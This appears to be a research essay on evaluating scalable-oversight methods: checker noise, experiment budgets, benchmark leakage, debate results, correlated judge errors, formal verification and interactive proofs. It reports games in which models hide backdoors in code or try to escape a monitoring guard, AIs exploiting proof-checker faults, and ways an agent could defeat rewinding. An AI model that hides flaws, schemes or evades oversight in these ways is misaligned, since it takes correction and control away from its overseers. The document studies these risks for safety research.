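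Suppose a judge gives the right verdict with probability a, the checker gives the right verdict with probability g, and their errors are independent. The experimenters see only how often the two agree, which happens when both are right or both are wrong:

m = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

If the judge is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and the checker is right 70% of the time (g = 0.7), then m = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The experimenters would report an accuracy of 66%, even though the judge is more accurate than the checker.

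If they know g, they can recover the judge's accuracy by solving for a:

a = (m + g − 1) / (2g − 1)

Here that gives 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9. But the correction makes the result much less precise. With 200 answers, the 66% has a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.4 increases this to about 16 points. The result also depends heavily on g. If the checker is right 75% of the time, the same 66% implies a judge who is right 82% of the time. At g = 0.5 the formula can't be used, because any judge, however accurate, would agree with a coin toss about half the time.

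To estimate g, experts have to recheck the verdicts on the answers used in the experiment. The share of broken tasks found in an audit, such as the 30% or so that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, can't be used as g, because a broken task can still give the right verdict on many patches.

A faulty checker can also distort the false-acceptance rate, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Suppose that 100 programs are right and 100 are wrong, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The tests fail 20 of the right programs and pass 10 of the wrong ones, so the experimenters label 110 programs wrong, 90 correctly and 20 incorrectly. If the judge's errors are independent of the tests' errors, the judge accepts 18 of the 90 and 18 of the 20. The measured false-acceptance rate is 36 out of 110, or 33%, but half of those 36 acceptances are correct, and the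 true rate is 20%.

### When both miss the same flaw

The correction for accuracy fails if the judge and the checker make the same mistakes. Take 100 programs on which the hidden tests give ten wrong verdicts. The judge gives 20 wrong verdicts, including the same ten. The two disagree on only ten programs, so m = 0.9. With g = 0.9, the formula gives

a = (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) / (1.8 − 1) = 1

The judge appears to be perfect, but is wrong about one program in five.

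Shared mistakes are likely in practice. For example, a student's quick checks and the hidden tests can both miss a bug that appears only on rare inputs. In mathematics, a referee and a judge may both trust a false claim because it looks like a familiar theorem.

Experimenters should recheck a random sample of all the answers, including those on which everyone agreed. They often recheck only the cases where the judge and checker disagree, because those seem to need explaining, but in this example that would miss all ten of the checker's errors.

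### A budget for 200 answers

A small study might have unaided judges assess 200 AI-written programs for new contest problems and 200 claims taken from AI-written proofs. A prover would then try to prove or disprove each claim in Lean. This example assumes that 20% of the AI's answers are wrong in each domain, that each program costs $1 to generate, and that the prover can settle every claim.

Each written proof costs $12, the cost per problem that *ProofCouncil* (2026) gives for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. The price of settling a claim is the textbook project's figure, rounded up. Judges of programs earn the top rate from Wen and colleagues' experiment, and judges of claims get an hour for each claim.

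| Expense | Contest programs | Mathematical claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 500 programs at $1: $500 | 50 proofs at $12: $600 |
| Writing and confirming Lean statements | – | 100 hours at $95: $9,500 |
| Running the check | A few dollars | 200 claims at $300: $60,000 |
| Judges | 200 verdicts at $9: $1,800 | 200 hours at $74: $14,800 |
| Expert recheck of 40 random answers | 40 hours at $111: $4,440 | 40 hours at $95: $3,800 |
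| Total | about $6,700 | about $88,700 |

The budget leaves out recruitment, software and the researchers' salaries. Its least certain assumption is the Lean price of $300 per claim. At $5 per claim, the mathematical part would cost just under $30,000, and nearly all of that would pay for people.

Using programs also gives a more precise answer for less money. Because tests are cheap, the experimenters can run them on all 500 programs before hiring a judge, then keep the 100 wrong ones and add 100 right ones. Doing the same in mathematics would mean settling 500 claims, so the mathematical part uses its 200 claims as they come, and only about 40 of them are wrong.

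If the judges accept 20% of the wrong answers in both domains, the 95% confidence intervals for the false-acceptance rate are

programs: 20 of 100 accepted, 13% to 29%

claims: 8 of 40 accepted, 10% to 35%

Both intervals allow only for chance. Four claims from the same proof may share a misunderstanding, which would make the second interval wider still.

This is enough to show whether judges have a serious problem, but not to compare two oversight methods. Suppose debate cuts the false-acceptance rate from 20% to 10%. The experimenters would need about 200 wrong answers under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With programs, they could generate 1,000, keep 400 and have different judges assess them under each method. That would cost less than $13,000 including the same recheck, plus the cost of the debates. With claims, they would need to settle about 1,000, and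 the Lean proofs alone would cost $300,000.

Referees could grade whole proofs instead, but 200 proofs would cost more than $230,000 at the estimated First Proof rate. New protein structures cost the most, at about $20 million for 200.

### Answers that leak into training data

Researchers usually publish an experiment's answers when it ends, and later models may memorise them, as some did with fixes in SWE-bench. A human judge assisted by a model that has memorised the answers also has access to the ground truth.

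First Proof's contributors may not discuss their unpublished results with an AI system unless the provider keeps no data. But First Proof also publishes the solutions, so each batch is fully protected only the first time it is used. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports second-batch results for a system called Ansatz, whose developers had turned off web search. Turning off search stops a system from looking up the solutions, but it doesn't help if the model has already trained on them.

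For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and comparing models on the rest. This is sound, but the set shrinks as more conjectures are solved. An oversight experiment can also use an older model as the judge, which can't have seen answers that appeared after its training, but the model that produces the answers still needs new tasks.

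### Tasks that become too easy

A task set can also stop being useful without any leak. Once the judge's AI assistant can solve the tasks alone, the judge can compare the assistant's answer with the one under review, and the experiment no longer has a capability gap. A stronger AI also produces fewer of the wrong answers that the experiment needs.

In late April 2026, First Proof's contributors tried the second batch of ten problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any. About a month later, the four systems in the official test solved seven of the problems between them. GPT-5.5 Pro, which the contributors' privacy rules had prevented them from trying earlier, solved four at about $12 per problem. The agent system ProofCouncil solved six at about $350 per problem.

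*From Solvers to Research* reports that in the third batch, released in October, ProofCouncil gave passing answers to nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra to seven. The problems and grading rules had changed, so comparing the two batches doesn't give a precise rate of progress. Still, a study that used ProofCouncil's answers to the third batch would have only one failing answer to show its judges.

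People are also poor at predicting how long a problem will stay too hard for AI. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for training AI, creates ones he is convinced no model will solve for two years. He then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and sees the answer half an hour later.

Experimenters can test for this by giving the assistant the tasks without the judge. If it does as well alone as the judge does with help, the task set is no longer useful for that judge. Experimenters need to repeat the test with every new assistant, and they should not let the provider keep the tasks.

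### Which domains renew their tasks

Generated SAT formulas are the easiest to replace. Nobody can have memorised the answers to new ones, and experimenters can make them larger when solvers improve.

The Protein Data Bank adds new entries every week, although experimenters must discard the many that resemble older ones. CASP provides harder targets, but only every two years.

Programming contests also produce new problems regularly, and their organisers already write tests for them. Fixes to open-source software are plentiful too, but they are usually public before anyone turns them into a benchmark.

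New problems are slowest to produce in research mathematics. New theorems appear all the time, but a usable problem needs an unpublished solution and a contributor willing to wait to publish it. For its second batch, First Proof also limited the human proofs to eight pages, had an expert check each proof, and discarded two candidate problems after trying them on AI models. The process, including grading, took from March to June and produced ten benchmark problems.

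## How closely these domains resemble real supervision

Cotra excluded Go from her 2021 proposal, although she thought that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably made moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. She excluded it because a simple program can tell who won, and training on that signal alone can bring out a system's full playing strength. Nobody has to work out how to convey what they want, as they would with health advice, which has no such signal.

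Proofs, contest programs and protein structures resemble Go in this respect, so her objection applies to them too. One reply is that experimenters can withhold the signal from both the judge and the training process. The judge must then rely only on their own judgment and whatever help the oversight method provides, as they would when evaluating health advice.

Experimenters control only the training they do themselves, and the AI has usually had a lot of training already. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes rewards that a program can check, such as test cases and formal proofs, as a core driver of recent progress. Models may therefore be unusually skilled at these tasks, and their mistakes may be unusual too. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggested that training on people's approval favours wrong programs that look right to people, which training on thorough tests doesn't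 do. So wrong answers from today's models may be easier to spot in code and mathematics than on tasks where training has had to rely on people's ratings.

A commenter on Cotra's proposal raised a different problem, that people often don't know what to ask for. Someone might ask an AI for a fusion generator, get a design that works, and never think to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The commenter compared this to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants, and the owner doesn't know enough law to explain it, so an owner who knew the law would probably get a better contract.

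The judge of a contest program has a fixed specification and doesn't have to wonder whether the problem should have asked for something else. That difficulty can still arise in mathematics, where Aletheia gave correct answers to questions other than the ones intended.

### Five features of real supervision

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a decision that AI companies may soon face. AI agents do much of the research into whether the next model is safe, and people must decide whether to trust the resulting "overall safety assessment". This is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The checkable domains share some features with this job:

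| | Agreed specification | Argument for the answer | Reason to mislead | What the judge can check | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Exact | The certificate itself | Only if the scoring program is lenient | Everything, by program | At once |
| Mathematical proofs | Usually exact | Complete | If training rewards convincing proofs | Single steps | Often weeks later |
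| Contest programs | Exact | The code, perhaps with an explanation | If training rewards approval or a few tests | Small inputs | Within minutes |
| Protein structures | A measurement and a cut-off | None | None in AlphaFold's training | A few distances, known relatives | Days to years later |
| Safety assessments | Disputed | Long, drawn from many studies | If training rewards approval | Single studies, but not easily how they combine | Possibly after the harm |

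Some tasks are easy to supervise even without an agreed specification. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. The institute's researchers worry about tasks that lack a specification and on which human judgment is also systematically wrong. They give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Contest programs can reproduce systematic mistakes, as Wen's students showed, but not a dispute between experts about what counts as a good answer.

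Proofs look most like real supervision when the AI has to justify its answer, because the judge evaluates the justification itself. Protein structures come with no argument, but that may be realistic too. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world. Their example is AlphaFold, which does well on a problem that looks intractable in general, probably because it has learned what the proteins that actually occur are like. An AI with this kind of advantage can be right without a reason a judge could follow, and experiments that use only proofs would never include such a case.

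None of the domains automatically gives the AI a reason to mislead, so experimenters have to add one through instructions or training. The institute's researchers argue that an AI's research could mislead people even if the AI is not scheming, because training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose a batch of reports contains ten errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and ten of a kind they catch 10% of the time, so that they catch half overall. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, one error of the first kind and nine of the second remain. The total has halved, but reviewers now catch only 18% of what is left. Someone counting only the errors that reviewers reported would see them fall from ten to about two and conclude that the reports had become much safer.

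Checking the parts helps a judge less with a safety assessment than with a proof. A proof is sound if every step is sound, but a safety assessment has to combine studies that may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten will be misleading about once in ten million cases. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would all mislead if it were wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the whole assessment has at least a 10% chance of being wrong too. A judge could examine each study carefully and still miss this shared risk. The institute's researchers say that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. Experiments that score one program or one proof step at a time don't test how well a method combines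 evidence.

Scientists often discover their mistakes when later experiments fail, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Bowman's MMLU trial did not reproduce this lack of feedback, but experimenters can do so by withholding judges' results until the series ends. The stakes are harder to reproduce. An experimental protein structure may arrive months after the judge's verdict, but nobody has to act on that verdict in the meantime.

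### Does a method that works on one task work on another?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared four games in which one language model, the guard, tries to stop another from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, the guard judges two models that argue for opposite answers.
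- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a program from APPS, the collection that Wen and colleagues used. The program must still pass its tests, and the guard tries to spot the fault.
- In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company while the guard monitors it. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

The researchers compared the models' general ability using Elo ratings, a system from chess. They fitted trends to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead of the first overseer. Oversight could happen in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The estimated success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

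The 51.7% is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would win half of all single debates. The games also have different rules, so subject matter can't explain the whole spread in results. Debates on four sets of questions allow a cleaner comparison. More capable judges did better on three of the sets, but ability made little difference on the fourth.

The effect of making the overseen model more capable also varied. In Debate, more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won much more often because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked and still passed the tests. Their hidden faults were no harder to spot. The higher win rate therefore mostly reflected better programming rather than better deception, and an experiment on another task might not reproduce it. The models, which included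 GPT-4o, are also old.

Kenton and colleagues found in July 2024 that the benefit of debate depended on the task. Their experiments included mathematics, coding and logic, where debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in earlier reading tests, according to a review by Elasky and colleagues. In the reading tests, only the debaters could see the passage that the questions were about. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage too, so part of the benefit had come from quoting evidence that the judge lacked. People who review a safety assessment won't have read every log and transcript behind it, so they are more like the judge without the passage. Experiments on contest code, where the judge sees the whole problem and program, could therefore understate how much debate would help these reviewers.

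When the judges in Elasky and colleagues' own experiment failed on visual puzzles, they tended to adopt the other model's way of looking at the problem, while on code they took shortcuts. Judges did less of their own checking after a critic had spoken. The drop was steepest for a small OpenAI model, which did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

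Elasky and colleagues suggest that, before using debate, developers check whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Developers can look for verification in the judge's transcripts on any task, but to compare the critic with the judge, they need answers already known to be right or wrong. On a task like a safety assessment, they would have to assume that the critic's advantage on code carries over.

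There is also little evidence that results with AI judges apply to people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with various kinds of help, none of which gave an overall advantage. Its authors knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy, where the AI argues for the answer it believes. Elasky's later successes with debate used models as judges.

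Experimenters could test transfer more directly on tasks that lie between contest code and a real safety assessment. The institute's researchers suggest using research projects that finished after the AI's training cutoff. A judge could read a project's early logs and the AI's interpretation of them, then decide whether to accept that interpretation, and the experimenters could compare the verdict with what the project eventually found. They could test a debate method developed on code this way without changing it. The later findings might be wrong, so the ground truth would be weaker than a Lean proof, but the judge would have to weigh incomplete and related evidence, as in a real safety assessment.

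### Judges that share the author's errors

AI critics and judges help only if they notice another model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. With four options, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are nearly right.

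*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. If it continues, a company that replaces its AI judge with a more capable one could end up with a judge that is more accurate but less independent.

A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds made many of the same mistakes, and this was also true of a product from a second company. The cause is unclear. The judges may have learned the same biases in training. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the "mistakes" are disagreements about the criteria.

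Code and mathematics are useful for these experiments because a failed test or a formal disproof doesn't depend on human raters' conventions. Experimenters can count how often a judge accepts wrong answers from its own model family and from others, with some confidence that the answers are wrong. The counts may not carry over to rubric grading, because models from different companies have trained on similar programming problems but may have learned different habits in other domains.

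The choice of questions can hide shared errors completely. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two expert models answer each question and kept only the questions on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to get natural disagreements without telling a model to defend an answer it doesn't believe. But suppose the experts are both right on 60 of 100 questions, disagree on 25 and give the same wrong answer on 15. The judge in the experiment sees only the 25. In real use, the judge would also see the 15 shared errors and would have little reason to doubt the experts' answers.

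Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer. When their critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than invented an objection to a right one. An experiment that forces the critic to object would miss this more common failure.

### Formal checking as the oversight itself

Researchers have so far used Lean and similar tools to score judges, but some want to use them for the supervision itself. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* starts from the possibility that nobody will find a way to make powerful AI trustworthy. People would then need to audit its work without trusting it, which formal proofs make possible for at least some software. For example, a company could refuse to run an AI's program unless it came with a proof that the program never sends data outside the company.

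The approach has an advantage over AI judges because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the program or whether that model shares the judge's blind spots. The programme's author concedes several weaknesses. An AI might find a fault in the checker, as happened repeatedly with Lean in 2026. A program could have every property that people specified and still be dangerous in a way they hadn't thought of. A very capable AI might not need a faulty program if it could persuade the people who read its output to act for it.

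*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the formal system check the answer while a person checks the question. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is beyond most mathematicians, but the statement fits on one line, so a person who understands only the statement can rely on a checked proof. Miranda acknowledges that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, a danger that several mistranslated theorems have already illustrated.

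The division works well for Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians agreed on the question centuries ago. Few things people want from an AI have such a short, settled statement. The company in the earlier example can specify that a program sends no data outside, but it would struggle to specify that the program's advice to customers is honest. Miranda is optimistic that mathematics can express even values and relationships. That may be true in principle, but nobody has written such a specification, and a judge would still have to decide whether it was right.

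According to the formal oversight programme, specification is the root problem and nobody has come close to solving it. A commenter argues, and the programme's author agrees, that better tools would only move the difficulty. Formalisation splits the question of whether an answer is right into two parts, whether it follows from the specification and whether the specification describes the world accurately. A program can check the first part, but checking inside the formal system cannot settle the second.

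The objection raised under Cotra's proposal applies here too. The person who forgot to ask whether a fusion generator could become a bomb would also leave that risk out of a formal specification, and a proof would then certify the dangerous design. Formal checking removes much of the judge's work in evaluating an answer, but the judge still needs help getting the specification right. Experimenters could study this problem by giving judges a plain description of a goal and several formal specifications, some with known omissions, and asking which ones they would accept. Experts would have to supply the ground truth, so the experiment would be a form of sandwiching.

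### When human judgment is part of the computation

Interactive-proof theory offers guarantees that hold however clever an untrusted prover is. Its best-known results assume that the verifier knows every step of the computation. Human judgment doesn't meet this assumption, because nobody can write it out as a program. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* therefore treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Suppose an AI reads a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. Much of that computation is mechanical, but at some points a lawyer would have to decide whether, say, an email amounts to a threat.

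A proof system is useful here only if it works with every oracle, and the famous results don't. Theorists have shown that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations that use an oracle. If the conclusion depends on one judgment in a million, for example, a verifier who can ask the lawyer only a few hundred questions will almost certainly miss it.

Debate gets round this by assuming that one of the two AI systems is truthful and will point to the false judgment. That is a strong assumption if people don't know whether they can trust any of their models. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* instead assumes that the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the judgments changed. In outline, the check works like this:

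1. The AI commits to an answer for every judgment the computation needs.
2. It proves that its conclusion follows from those answers.
3. The verifier picks some of the answers at random and compares them with the lawyer's.

Suppose the correct conclusion would stay the same even if up to 1% of the judgments were changed. If the AI's conclusion is wrong, more than 1% of its answers must be false. The chance that 300 randomly chosen answers include none of the false ones is less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, whether the computation needs ten thousand judgments or a million.

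The verifier also restores the AI to a saved state before each question, so the AI can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. This protection fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, as an agent with internet access might. In a first test, which used an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier needed about 76 queries to check computations that contained up to 67 million.

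A conclusion that rests on many small judgments, such as whether most customers complained, is plausibly robust to a few errors. An ordinary written proof is not, because one false step can ruin the argument. A safety assessment could depend just as heavily on whether a single experiment resembled real use.

These guarantees also treat the person's answers as correct by definition. If lawyers consistently misread a certain kind of email, the protocol will confirm the wrong conclusion. Lechner and colleagues studied how wrong verdicts can affect an AI that learns from debates. In ordinary online learning, a learner can limit the extra mistakes from k wrong labels to about k, plus a smaller term. In the worst debate problems they constructed, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. These constructed cases show that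 errors can multiply, but they don't show that errors usually do.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops the assumption that the person is always right. It gives guarantees for a person who runs a series of checks on a claim, but anyone using those guarantees must supply limits on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out. For example, if a conference schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one of them, checking 20 at random misses the conflict 90% of the time.

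More checks catch more false claims, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one, because the protocol rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, a true claim has about a 36% chance of passing 50 checks.

Experiments with programs and proofs can measure how often people make such mistakes, at least on those tasks. Someone doing a safety assessment would have to justify a limit on that rate without knowing the right answers, and the theory includes no method for doing that.
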